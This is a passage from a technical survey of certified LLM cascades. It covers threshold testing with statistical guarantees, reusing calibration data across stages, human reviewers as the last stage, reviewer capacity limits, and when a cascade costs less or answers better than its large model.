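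He and colleagues use up to 32 first thresholds and 64 second thresholds, or 2,048 pairs. With δ = 0.05, the imaginary gambler must turn $1 into 32/0.05 = $640 to certify a pair. The test limits each stake so that the gambler loses at most half the money on one disagreement. With this limit, certifying 90% agreement on the collection of 9,378 takes at least 119 labels, even if there are no disagreements. An exact binomial test at the same level would need 62. Splitting δ over all 2,048 pairs instead of 32 tracks would raise the test's minimum from 119 labels to about 195. Adding more second thresholds doesn't change δ/L, so the second list can be as fine as the operator likes.

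### What CascadeFilter measured

The main experiments covered 13 filtering tasks, with a target of 90% agreement and δ = 0.05. On average, the small model settled 58% of documents from the extracts and 28% from the full text, which left 15% for GPT-5.5. Agreement averaged 94.1%. The cost rose to 1.88 times the original without the first stage and to 1.64 times without the second.

In two further comparisons, tuning the thresholds stage by stage cost 2.65 times as much as the joint search, and splitting δ over all the pairs cost 2.40 times as much. These ratios are less convincing than they look because accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.8% when the researchers split δ over all the pairs. That stricter test should have sent more documents to GPT-5.5 and brought the answers closer to GPT-5.5's. He and colleagues also say their cost totals still need an audit.

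The certification results have problems too. Each task had 20 runs with fresh calibration samples, and agreement fell below 90% in 9 of the 260 runs, or 3.5%. But six of the nine misses were on a single task, which asked whether an airline dialogue ended in a cancellation. If the chance of a miss were at most 5%, the chance of six or more misses in 20 runs would be at most about 1 in 3,000. He and colleagues say they need the logs of individual runs to resolve this.

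The sample sizes are also uncertain. By the paper's stated rule, three of the tasks used 119 labels, so only a pair with no disagreements in the sample could pass. The chosen pairs disagreed with GPT-5.5 on about 2% to 5% of documents. At a rate of 4%, a sample of 119 has less than a 1% chance of containing no disagreements. The released code draws at least 500 labels by default, which might explain how these pairs passed. The proof does not depend on any of this, but the experiments don't yet confirm that the software meets the guarantee.

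### Shifting every threshold together

*Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing* (Shankar, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) also tests a complete cascade, but its stages can differ in the question asked and the part of the document read, as well as in the model. For example, to find Supreme Court opinions that overturn a lower court's decision, a cheap model can first answer the easier question of whether a short excerpt mentions a lower court. A language model proposes such questions, and the system builds the cascade by repeatedly adding the stage that cuts the cost most.

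After building the cascade, the system certifies it on labelled documents that it did not use for building. It first makes every threshold stricter by moving it up five places in the ranking of confidence scores. It then tests the whole cascade. After each pass, it moves every threshold down one place and tests again. At the first failure, it returns to the last setting that passed. The system moves thresholds by rank because the scores cluster near 1, where steps of a fixed size would work badly.

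This procedure has a single sequence, so every test can use all of δ, however many stages the cascade has. But it can't tighten one threshold to compensate for loosening another. In the example above, a sequence that went from (0.90, 0.95) to (0.80, 0.85) would find the certified pair that uses the fewest units. A sequence that went from (0.90, 0.85) to (0.80, 0.75) would fail at the second step and keep the first pair, which uses 8,100 units.

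On eight document tasks with a 90% target, these cascades cost 48.5% less to run than two-model cascades with comparable guarantees, and 86.2% less than the large model alone. After including the cost of building the cascade, the saving over two-model cascades was 36% at production scale. The models were GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, both from 2024. The two-model cascades were certified the same way, so the savings come from easier questions and shorter inputs rather than a better test.

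The guarantee in these experiments was also weak. Shankar and colleagues set δ to 0.25, which allows one cascade in four to miss its target. For most tasks they had 100 documents for certification. With that many, a binomial test passes with up to seven disagreements at δ = 0.25, but only up to four at δ = 0.05.

### Why deferred calibration queries are not ordinary queries

An operator who sets thresholds one stage at a time often has only one calibration set, so the natural procedure is to set the second threshold using the calibration queries that the first one defers. Those queries are no longer exchangeable with live deferred queries, because only the calibration queries helped choose the first threshold.

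*Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which this breaks a guarantee. The paper's application is inventory planning, where each case must pass a series of thresholds and each threshold applies only to cases that passed the earlier ones. Similarly, later stages of a cascade receive only the queries that earlier stages deferred.

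Suppose there are 40 calibration cases and one new case, each a random number between 0 and 1. The first cutoff keeps the smaller numbers and should pass at least half of all cases. The second keeps the larger of the remaining numbers and should pass at least half of those. A new case should therefore pass both cutoffs at least 25% of the time.

The conformal rule puts the first cutoff at position 41/2, rounded up, which is the 21st smallest number. That leaves 21 calibration cases, including the one that set the cutoff. The second cutoff is at position 22/2 = 11 from the top of those 21, which is the 11th smallest of the original 40. A new case passes both cutoffs if its number falls between the 11th and the 21st smallest. The 40 numbers create 41 gaps, and the new number is equally likely to fall in any of them. Ten of the gaps lie between the two cutoffs, so the new case passes both with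 probability 10/41, or 24.4%.

The shortfall arises because the case that set the first cutoff always passes its own test. If the operator removes that case, 20 cases remain and the second cutoff moves to the 10th smallest number. A new case then passes with probability 11/41, or 26.8%.

For two stages of this type, the shortfall is at most (1 − β)/(N + 1), where β is the second stage's target and N is the number of calibration cases, so it shrinks quickly with more data. With targets of one half, the bound is 1.2 percentage points for 40 cases and 0.05 points for 1,000. With other targets, the same mistake can instead raise the pass rate above the target.

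### Three ways to keep the guarantee

The first remedy is to use fresh data at every stage. The operator runs the new cases through the earlier thresholds, which are now fixed, and calibrates on those that get through. Yang and colleagues prove that this keeps the guarantee on average, even if the operator retrains the second score after seeing the first stage's results.

If all the scores are fixed in advance, the operator can reuse one calibration set under a strict-survivor rule, where a calibration case continues only if its score is strictly below the cutoff. This removes the case whose score set the cutoff. A new case can still continue if its score equals the cutoff.

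Blocked reuse is a compromise between these two. Stages whose scores are fixed together share one calibration set, and the operator collects a new set only after retraining a score.

The table gives the smallest calibration sets that can produce usable cutoffs in a three-stage example from the paper. In this example, 90.9% of cases should pass the first threshold, 86.4% the first two and 81.8% all three. The sizes for fresh data and blocked reuse assume that the number of cases reaching each stage equals its average, so an operator would need larger sets in practice.

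| Method | Separate sets | Smallest total |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data at every stage | 3 | 52 |
| Blocked reuse, with one retraining after the first stage | 2 | 31 |
| Strict-survivor reuse, with fixed scores | 1 | 20 |

A calibration set shared by all stages only has to be large enough for the most demanding stage, while using a fresh set for each stage requires enough cases to meet every stage's requirement separately. In a simulation with ten stages and 300 calibration cases in total, using fresh sets left at least one stage without a usable cutoff in about two thirds of the runs. With 1,200 cases, this never happened.

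Retraining a score on calibration cases and then reusing those cases to set its threshold is much riskier. The score may have memorised them, so its values on them may be no guide to its values on new cases. Yang and colleagues show that a rule that stays valid for every possible retrained score can never set a tighter cutoff than the fresh cases alone would give. If there are no fresh cases, the only valid cutoff passes everything.

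For a model cascade, fresh data requires less labelling than these totals suggest, because the earlier stages can run without labels. Suppose each of three stages needs 80 accepted answers, and the stages accept 60%, 20% and 10% of all traffic. One shared set would need 800 queries. Separate sets would need 134, 400 and 800 queries, or 1,334 in total. But the operator only has to label the queries that reach the stage under test, so the separate sets need 134 + 160 + 160 = 454 labels, compared with 800 for a shared set labelled in full at the start.

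### Sequential tests on one shared set

Jung and colleagues test all their judges on one shared calibration set. They list the thresholds in advance, so they avoid setting a cutoff from a calibration query, which is what breaks the example above. But they still use labels to choose among those thresholds, including labels for queries that the judge then defers.

In the running example, the small model's test passed at 0.80 and failed at 0.75. The 600 queries that score at least 0.80 leave the cascade. The 100 queries between 0.75 and 0.80 go on to the next model, although the small model's errors on them stopped the test.

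Jung and colleagues' guarantee relies on each judge failing with probability at most δ/K. For the second judge, this bound is justified if its calibration queries are a random sample of the queries that reach it. They are not when the judges share a calibration set, so the argument does not establish the guarantee in that case. The guarantee may still hold, but proving it requires a further step.

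A rough calculation on the running example, which is not a published result, suggests that the effect is usually small. After 18 errors in the first 600 answers, the test at 0.75 fails only if the next 100 contain at least eight errors. Suppose the small model's true error rate on such queries is 7%. A new sample of 100 answers would contain seven errors on average, but when the test fails, the 100 answers contain about 9.5 on average. The next model's 400 calibration queries therefore include about 2.5 too many that the small model got wrong.

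Since models tend to fail on the same queries, this usually makes the calibration set slightly too hard and the second test slightly too strict. The risk is that the second model does better on exactly the queries the first gets wrong, which would make the set too easy, but by no more than 2.5 errors. Ordinary sampling error is larger, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 errors for a model that makes 24 errors in 200 accepted answers.

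Without further assumptions, the provable guarantee is much weaker. The first test has seven possible outcomes, since it can select any of the six thresholds or defer everything. If the second test runs at 0.025, its chance of certifying a bad threshold could be as high as 7 × 0.025 = 17.5%. Running the second test at 0.025/7, the correction CascadeFilter makes for its tracks, restores the guarantee. This raises the number of error-free answers needed to certify a 5% limit from 72 to 110.

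The operator can also replace only the affected queries. The first test never used the labels of the 300 queries that score below 0.75, so those queries can still be used as fresh data. To do this, the operator draws 400 new deferred queries, labels only those that score between 0.75 and 0.80, and replaces each of the others with one of the unused old queries. This takes about 100 new labels instead of 400.

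Some methods can share a calibration set without modification. CompCRC's stage checks can all use the same queries because they test a fixed cascade. Conformal Cascade already sets every cutoff from the full calibration set.

### What separate checks add, and what they cost

A test of the whole cascade can pass even when one stage has a high error rate. In the example that opened the previous section, the small and medium models' combined error rate of 5.25% has an upper bound of about 6.7% at 95% confidence. The cascade would therefore pass a test with a 7% error limit, even though 12% of the medium model's answers are wrong, which testing each stage separately would reveal.

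Separate tests on conditional error are also more robust to changes in the mix of traffic. If every stage has a conditional error of at most 7%, the cascade's error is also at most 7%, whatever share of the answers each stage gives. The bound from the single test applies only to the mix in the calibration set. If the medium model's share of accepted answers rose from 25% to 50%, with both models' error rates unchanged, the combined rate would rise from 5.25% to 7.5%. Separate tests also make it easier to replace a model, because the certificates for the earlier stages remain valid, whereas a single test has to be repeated for the whole cascade after any replacement.

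Testing each stage separately takes more data than testing the whole cascade at once, at least when the stages share a limit on accepted-error risk. A single test for a 5% limit at 95% confidence passes with two errors in 124 queries. If three stages each get a third of the limit and a third of δ, each stage's test passes with two errors only if the sample has about 460 queries. The observed error rates are similar (1.6% for the single test and 1.3% for the three stages combined), but the separate tests need almost four times as many labels.

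An operator with few labels can use the single test to certify the whole cascade and still count each stage's errors on the same queries. These counts don't guarantee any stage's error rate, but 24 errors in 200 answers from the medium model would be reason enough to examine it before launch.

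## Making people the last stage

When models defer queries to a person, the error rate users experience also depends on that person's accuracy. People cost more than models, may take hours to reply, can handle only so many cases a day, and are sometimes wrong. Much of the research assumes that every deferred query is answered correctly.

Suppose a reviewer replaces the large model in the running example. The small model keeps 600 answers, 18 of them wrong, and the reviewer answers the other 400. A reviewer who errs on 5% of those adds 20 errors, for a final error of 38 / 1,000 = 3.8%. A reviewer who errs on 20% adds 80, for a final error of 9.8%, compared with 7.8% with the large model, which errs on 15% of the same queries. Accepted-error risk is 1.8% in every case, so certifying it gives users no information about the reviewer's accuracy.

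The reviewer's error rate also affects how much the cascade should defer. The table applies both error rates to the six thresholds from the earlier calibration table, assuming each rate stays the same at every threshold.

| Threshold | Sent to the reviewer | Small model's errors | Final error, reviewer errs on 5% | Final error, reviewer errs on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 850 | 2 | 4.5% | 17.2% |
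| 0.90 | 700 | 6 | 4.1% | 14.6% |
| 0.85 | 550 | 12 | 4.0% | 12.2% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 18 | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| 0.75 | 300 | 28 | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| 0.70 | 200 | 45 | 5.5% | 8.5% |

With the better reviewer, final error is lowest at a threshold of 0.80. Raising the threshold to 0.85 sends the reviewer 150 more queries, of which the reviewer would get 7.5 wrong on average, while the small model got 6 wrong. A stricter threshold can therefore increase final error. A fixed-sequence test for a 5% limit on final error would fail at 0.95, where the upper bound is about 5.6%, and never reach 0.80, where the bound is just under 5%. The operator should therefore use separate data to choose the threshold where the test starts.

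*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) reports results for a system that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. On 1,000 cases, the system was right on 96.8% of those it decided alone, and it sent to human review 96.3% of the cases it would have gotten wrong. The errors that escaped review were 0.5% of all cases, which implies that the system decided only about one case in six. Sending a case to review does not ensure that it is decided correctly, however. If lawyers erred on 5% of the cases they reviewed, their mistakes would affect about 4% of all cases, roughly eight times as many as the system's.

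### Two designs for calling a person

A query doesn't have to pass through every model before it reaches a person. Zellinger and Thomson (2024), in *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, let any model in the chain refuse a query on behalf of the whole system, an arrangement they call a hierarchical chain with multi-level abstention. Each model estimates the probability p that its answer is right and compares it with two thresholds, r and a:

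- If p ≥ a, the system returns the answer.
- If r ≤ p < a, the query goes to the next model.
- If p < r, the system refuses the query, which can then go to a person.

The last model has only the refusal threshold, so a chain of k models has 2k − 1 thresholds. Early refusal makes sense because the same questions tend to be hard for models of different sizes. At the paper's prices of $0.30, $0.80 and $5.00 per million tokens for three Llama 3 models, a query that the first model refuses costs $0.30 per million tokens, while one that the last model refuses costs $6.10 because all three have run.

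The researchers estimate p by fitting a logistic regression to 50 labelled questions. They first replace each raw token probability q with log(1/(1 − q)), because the raw values cluster near 1. This turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9.

On MMLU, the chain cut the error rate of Llama 3 405B by 30% when it could refuse 20% of questions. It also matched that model's tradeoff between errors and refusals for under $3 per million tokens instead of $5. In a chain of two smaller models, letting the first model refuse as well cost 7% less than letting only the last one refuse.

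These models are now outdated, and the 30% reduction in error may be less impressive than it sounds. Zellinger and Thomson define error as a share of all questions, so refusing a random 20% of them would cut it by 20%. If the 30% uses that definition, the error rate among answered questions fell by only 12.5%. They also estimated errors from the predicted probabilities instead of counting wrong answers, and picked the best of over 50 million threshold combinations. The chain has no guaranteed error rate, although they suggest adding one with Geifman and El-Yaniv's method.

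Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, use separate signals to decide when to call a larger model and when to call a person. A Bayesian logistic regression, fitted to 100 labelled questions, estimates the probability that each answer is right and the standard deviation of that estimate. If the standard deviation is too high, the question goes to a person. Otherwise, if the probability is too low, the larger model writes a new answer, and the question then goes to a person only if the new answer's standard deviation is too high.

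With suitable thresholds, the system would send a small model's answer rated 40% ± 2% to the large model and one rated 70% ± 10% to a person. But the standard deviation measures how precisely the calibration data determine the probability, not how likely the answer is to be wrong. If the large model's answer is rated 30% ± 2%, the system returns it.

The thresholds are meant to minimise the system risk

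R = P(error and no abstention) + λ_c · E[cost] + λ_a · P(abstention),

where abstention means calling a person. The experiments set λ_a to 0.1, so ignoring computing costs, a call to a person is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 10%. This assumes that the person is always right. For someone who errs at rate h, the price of a call should be λ_a + h, or 0.15 for a reviewer who errs on 5% of cases.

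The other weight, λ_c, was 0.00001 and multiplied the cost of a model's answer. That cost was the model's size in billions of parameters times the sum of its input tokens and five times its output tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model that reads 200 tokens and writes 300 therefore adds 8 × 1,700 × 0.00001 = 0.136 to the risk, which is more than deferring to a person adds.

The loss given for adjusting the thresholds has a more serious problem. It replaces the first term of R with 1 − E[correct], where only a model's answer can count as correct. This term therefore counts every abstention as an error, so calling a person adds 1.1 to the loss in total, while a wrong answer adds 1. If the code follows the printed formula, the system learns to avoid calling people even when its answer is sure to be wrong.

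The experiments tested Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and two sets of medical exam questions (MedQA and MedMCQA). The first test used only the models and measured the accuracy gained per unit of extra cost, compared with switching entirely from the small model to the large one. When the large model checked the small one's answers, this figure was 118% higher on ARC-Easy and 38% higher on ARC-Challenge, but not clearly higher on the medical questions. When the small model checked its own answers, the figure was not clearly higher on any dataset.

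In the second test, the system updated its thresholds after each batch of answers from a simulated person, for whom the answer key stood in. On three datasets, the cascade accumulated less system risk over 1,000 questions than either model with its own abstention threshold, but its advantage on MedQA was unclear.

### Certifying which alarms to silence

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) provides the guarantee that those two designs lack, but only for the cases that never reach a person. Syed and Yasaei used 5,037 hospital alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. Experts had judged 71% of the alarms to be false. A neural network estimates the probability that each alarm is genuine. The system suppresses alarms below a lower threshold, retains those above an upper one, and defers the rest for review, so clinicians would deal with both the retained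 and the deferred alarms.

The certified quantity is

P(genuine, given suppressed) ≤ α, with 95% confidence.

This is conditional error, where suppressing an alarm counts as acceptance. The guarantee doesn't cover the upper threshold or what clinicians do with the alarms they receive.

An early version of the method used a fixed-sequence test that started at the smallest, and so strictest, value of the lower threshold. The test certified nothing in 45 combinations of training run and error limit. In a later check, this starting value suppressed no alarms in 15 of 18 runs, which stops the test at its first step regardless of the error limit.

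The corrected method tests all 59 thresholds with a Bonferroni correction and, of those that pass, uses the one that suppresses the most false alarms. To certify a 5% limit, a threshold with no errors now needs 138 suppressed alarms instead of 59, but a threshold that fails no longer blocks the others. Starting the original test at a looser threshold might also have worked, but Syed and Yasaei did not try it.

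They tested the corrected method in three training runs on the dataset's published split and in 15 runs on other splits of the same data.

| Data and limit | Runs certified | False alarms suppressed | Genuine, among suppressed | Genuine alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published split, 5% | 3 of 3 | 74.8% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Published split, 10% | 3 of 3 | 87.4% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| Other splits, 5% | 14 of 15 | 57.3% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
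| Other splits, 10% | 15 of 15 | 88.9% | 7.2% | 17.2% |

On the published split with a 5% limit, the system suppressed an average of 260 of the 482 test alarms, two of them genuine. Clinicians would have received the other 222, of which about 61% were genuine, compared with 28% before suppression.

The last two columns use different denominators. With a 10% limit on the other splits, 7.2% of suppressed alarms were genuine, but those were 17.2% of all genuine alarms. A hospital would care about the second figure, but the certificate does not bound it, so Syed and Yasaei recommend the 5% limit.

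The margin for sampling error was necessary. On the other splits, a threshold tuned to 5% without a margin exceeded the limit in 10 of 15 runs, while the corrected method stayed within it in all 14 runs it certified. But the limit did not hold for every kind of alarm. Among suppressed alarms with no usable pulse signal, 16 of 213 (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 2.9% when all signals were present. These alarms are only about 6% of the total, so a hospital could send them all to clinicians without adding much to their workload.

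The guarantee assumes independent alarms, but many came from the same recording. The dataset also leaves out alarms that the experts found hard to label. The study was retrospective and involved no clinicians, so it does not measure how well they would handle the alarms passed to them.

### How people handle deferred cases

Medical studies have often estimated a cascade's accuracy by combining a model's outputs with decisions that clinicians had already made. CoDoC, a 2023 system, learned from such records when to rely on an AI model's reading of a scan and when to rely on clinicians. On British breast-screening data, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, at the same false-negative rate and with 66% less work for clinicians. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial AI systems tested. *CT-based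 artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system that reduced the need for radiologists to assess liver fibrosis by 74% to 92%.

The gain in accuracy can be small when the model is already better than the person. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared ways of detecting acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, on chest X-rays. Physicians alone were right 80.8% of the time, the model alone 84.7%, and the model with deferral to physicians 86.9%. The confidence intervals for the last two overlap widely.

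Combining old records in this way assumes that people decide the same way when they know a model has deferred. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians choosing treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. The analysis covered decisions on which the model's prediction was usually wrong. Clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the prediction. When the system hid the prediction and displayed "the model defers to you", they regained only part of the lost accuracy. They also left patients who needed treatment untreated more often than without AI, especially if they had not used AI in their work before. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so the order may explain some of the difference from that baseline.

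In an earlier experiment, described in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. Participants were more accurate when they were told that the model had deferred but were not shown its prediction. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on half of them, which made its prediction useless as a hint. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) reports another experiment, in which delegation by an AI system improved people's performance and satisfaction whether or not they knew about it. The effect of a deferral message evidently depends on the task and the wording, so an operator should measure reviewers' errors with the interface they will use.

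People's accuracy also depends on the mix of cases deferred to them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that deferral rules send people a disproportionate share of rare classes. Three rules were set to defer about 10% of chest X-rays, and they deferred between 38% and 48% of those in the rare class. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth. Their accuracy was 75% when the classes were balanced, but 65% or 66% when one class made up 90% of the images.

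People did worse on whichever class was common. They recognised 72% of smooth galaxies in the balanced set, 62% when nearly all the galaxies were smooth, and 79% when few were. This may be because they expected a more even mix. After a long run of identical answers, participants with lopsided sets were more likely to switch to a wrong answer. Because accuracy varies with the mix, a reviewer's error rate on a random sample of traffic is a poor estimate of their error rate on deferred cases. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven.

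Accuracy did not fall over the 150 images, so the experiment showed no sign of fatigue. But it was a single session of simple judgements, and a reviewer working full shifts on difficult cases might tire.

### When reviewers run out of time

A limit on reviewers' time can conflict with a limit on errors. Suppose the operator promises a final error rate of at most 4%, and reviewers err on 5% of cases and can take 300 of every 1,000 queries. In the first table of this section, only the 0.85 and 0.80 thresholds keep the final error rate within 4%, but they send reviewers 550 and 400 of every 1,000 queries. The thresholds that fit the reviewers' capacity, 0.75 and 0.70, give error rates of 4.3% and 5.5%. No threshold in the table meets both limits, even before the operator allows for sampling error.

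If 1,000 queries arrive each day and the operator keeps the 0.80 threshold, 100 of them will have no reviewer, and the result depends on what happens to those 100.

| Policy for the extra 100 queries | Final error | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Small model answers the 100 with the highest scores | 4.3% | None |
| Small model answers the last 100 to arrive | 7.1% | None |
| Large model answers the last 100 to arrive | 4.8% | 100 more calls |
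| Nobody answers | 3.3% | 100 queries unanswered |
| The queries wait for a reviewer | 3.8% | Backlog grows by 100 a day |

A team can easily adopt the second policy by accident if its software returns the small model's answer whenever the review queue is full. The small model is wrong on 37.5% of the queries it defers, so this nearly doubles the final error.

It may be better to put the large model between the small model and the reviewers. Suppose it answers 200 of the 400 deferred queries and gets 8 of them wrong. If reviewers err on 5% of the other 200, the total is 18 + 8 + 10 = 36 errors, or 3.6%, and reviewers have time to spare. The queries left for reviewers are probably harder than the original 400, but the cascade meets the 4% limit as long as reviewers err on at most 7% of them.

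If no design meets both limits, the operator has to hire more reviewers, offer a weaker guarantee, or leave some queries unanswered, and should decide which before launch. When nobody reviews a case, the system should default to the action that would do less harm if wrong, which for a heart alarm means letting it sound.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the threshold to the length of the queue. Their rule defers a query when the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the penalty for a review, including the delay it causes for later cases. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. If a review carries a penalty of 0.1 when the queue is empty, the system defers answers with less than a 90% chance of being right. If a long queue raises the review penalty to 0.4, the system defers only answers below 60%. When the queue is full,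 the system returns the model's answer.

This rule minimises total cost, but it lets more wrong answers through when the service is busy, and Saketos and colleagues assume that experts never err. An operator can combine such a rule with a guarantee by certifying the accepted-error risk at the loosest threshold the rule may use, since stricter thresholds can only lower that risk. The guarantee then holds only if the system never accepts an answer that scores below that threshold, even when the queue is full.

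Reviewers also need spare capacity. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) treats capacity as a long-run limit, but daily deferrals vary around their average. If each of 1,000 daily queries independently has a 40% chance of deferral, the average is 400 reviews a day, but the team needs capacity for about 436 to clear the day's cases on 99% of days. Similar queries often arrive in bursts, so logged daily counts are a better basis for staffing than this estimate.

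## Checking that the cascade is worth its cost

A certified cascade can cost more than the large model alone, because every query pays for the small model and the deferred queries pay for both. Let c_S and c_L be the average costs of a call to the small and the large model, and let a be the share of queries that the small model accepts. Then

expected cost per query = c_S + (1 − a)·c_L.

The large model alone costs c_L per query, so the cascade is cheaper when c_S + (1 − a)·c_L < c_L, which simplifies to

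a > c_S / c_L.

A cascade lowers costs only if the share of queries the small model accepts, a, is larger than the ratio of its cost to the large model's, c_S/c_L. The saving, as a share of the large model's cost, is a − c_S/c_L. In the running example, the small model accepts 60% of queries and costs a tenth as much as the large one, so the cascade saves 60% − 10% = 50% and costs 5 units per query instead of 10. Elbakoury and colleagues use the same cost formula and warn that a cascade is not automatically cheaper than calling the large model directly.

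The next table varies the price ratio for three of the example's thresholds. A minus sign means the cascade costs more than the large model alone.

| Price of a large-model call, in small-model calls | Break-even acceptance | Saving at 0.95 (15% accepted) | Saving at 0.80 (60% accepted) | Saving at 0.70 (80% accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4% | 11% | 56% | 76% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 50% | 70% |
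| 3 | 33% | −18% | 27% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 67% | −52% | −7% | 13% |

The price ratio therefore limits how strict an error guarantee the operator can offer while still saving money. At a ratio of 3, a 27% saving becomes an 18% loss if the error limit requires raising the threshold to 0.95.

For K stages, let r_k be the share of all queries that reach stage k. The expected cost is

c₁ + r₂·c₂ + … + r_K·c_K, where r_k = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a_{k−1}),

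and each a_j is the acceptance rate among the queries that reach stage j, not among all queries. Suppose the medium model from the earlier example costs 3 units per call. It accepts 200 of the 400 queries that the small model defers, so the cascade costs 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.2 units. An operator who used the medium model's 75% acceptance rate on all queries would have predicted 3.2.

The medium model lowers the total cost only if it accepts more than 3/10 of the queries it receives, or 120 of the 400. But the threshold at which it accepted 200 failed the test for a 5% error limit. With a stricter threshold that accepted only its 120 most confident answers, it would pass with at most one error. If it can't pass while accepting at least 120, it should be removed from the cascade.

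These formulas also assume that the large model costs the same on deferred queries as on others. Deferred queries may be longer or need more reasoning. If they cost 13 units on average instead of 10, the two-model cascade costs 1 + 0.4 × 13 = 6.2 units. Operators should use their logs to calculate the large model's average cost on deferred queries.

### Samples, labels and waiting time

Some deferral scores require several answers from the small model. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, work out the price of this. With k samples per query and a deferral rate d, the cascade is cheaper than the large model alone only if

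c_L / c_S > k / (1 − d).

In the running example, the ratio is 10 and the deferral rate is 40%, so the operator can afford fewer than six samples. Ten would bring the total to 14 units per query, and the 16 that Conformal Cascade draws would cost more than a large-model call before anything was deferred. (If the provider charges only once for reading a long prompt, extra samples cost less than full calls.)

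Pishehvar and colleagues tested a score based on how much the small model's sampled answers disagree in meaning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it ranked a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one 87% of the time. Deferring by this score was up to nine points more accurate than deferring the same number of queries at random. But that comparison counts the whole batch of samples as one unit of cost. The large model was about twelve times the size of the small one, so if price is proportional to size, a cascade that draws ten samples per query is cheaper than sending every query to the large model only when it defers less than about 17% of them.

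Calibration labels are a fixed cost. If the operator in the example runs both models on 1,000 queries to calibrate, that costs 11,000 units, which the cascade recovers after 2,200 live queries at a saving of 5 units each. Human labels can cost far more. If a large-model call costs one cent and a human label costs a dollar, the cascade needs 200,000 queries to recover the cost of 1,000 labels. An operator who recalibrates every month needs that much traffic every month to break even.

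For a fixed collection, the labelled documents are already answered, which softens the cost. With 10,000 documents, of which the large model labels 1,000 for calibration, the total is

10,000 + 1,000 × 10 + 9,000 × 0.4 × 10 = 56,000 units,

compared with 100,000 for the large model alone. The saving is 44% instead of 50%. With only 1,200 documents, it would be zero.

Average waiting time follows the same formula as cost. If the small model takes half a second, the large one takes three seconds, and 40% of queries are deferred, the average wait is 0.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.7 seconds. But users whose queries are deferred wait 3.5 seconds, longer than if their queries had gone straight to the large model. This may be unacceptable for a service that promises a maximum response time, even when the average improves.

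### When a cascade is more accurate than its large model

A cascade sometimes beats its own large model, and operators may hope for better answers as well as lower bills. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, give an identity that shows when this can happen. On deferred queries, the cascade returns exactly what the large model would have returned, so the two have the same accuracy there. Any difference must come from the queries that the small model keeps:

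cascade accuracy − large model's accuracy = a × (small model's accuracy on kept queries − large model's accuracy on kept queries).

In the example, the small model is right on 582 of the 600 queries it keeps, and the large model would have been right on 584. The cascade's accuracy minus the large model's is therefore 0.6 × (97.0% − 97.3%) = −0.2 percentage points, or two extra errors per 1,000 queries. The large model's advantage on the hard queries doesn't affect this difference. Correcting the small model's mistakes there only raises the cascade's accuracy above the small model's.

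Rao and Callison-Burch applied this to judges that grade answers against a rubric. Their first stage was a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. They tested two, Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity, on 5,003 human-labeled verdicts from nine test sets. The fallbacks were fast, lower-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev. At those prices, accepting 3.5% of cases is enough for the first stage to pay for itself with any of these fallbacks.

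It was therefore easy to save money with a cascade but hard to improve accuracy. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no cascade that started with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.0 percentage points in the main runs. Jev and the language models tended to make the same mistakes. When the language models judged the cases on which Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of their verdicts matched Jev's, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent.

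One setting on HelpSteer2, a set of graded chatbot replies, illustrates the identity. The cascade scored 52.8%, below Gemini's 54.3%, because Gemini would have been slightly more accurate on the cases Jev kept (56.1% against 54.5%). Deferring did help on the deferred cases, where Gemini alone was right 16 times and Jev alone once.

A cascade can be more accurate than its fallback and still be less accurate than another alternative. On a set of student essays, a cascade that started with the Decider was 17.4 points more accurate than its fallback. But the Decider alone, when asked for a numerical level instead of a label, was 3.7 points more accurate than the cascade.

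The researchers also checked whether the savings would hold on new data. On six of the nine test sets, a threshold chosen in hindsight let the cascade match the best language-model judge for 10% to 59% of its cost. They then split each set into random halves 50 times, chose a threshold on each half, and tested it on the other. The cascade matched the judge in only 46% to 64% of the held-out halves.

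That is roughly what to expect from a threshold with no margin for sampling error. The shortfalls were small, averaging 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points, and the cascades cost 16% to 48% as much as the judge. An operator could reasonably accept that trade, but would need a proper test before promising to match the judge.

### Deciding before the small model runs

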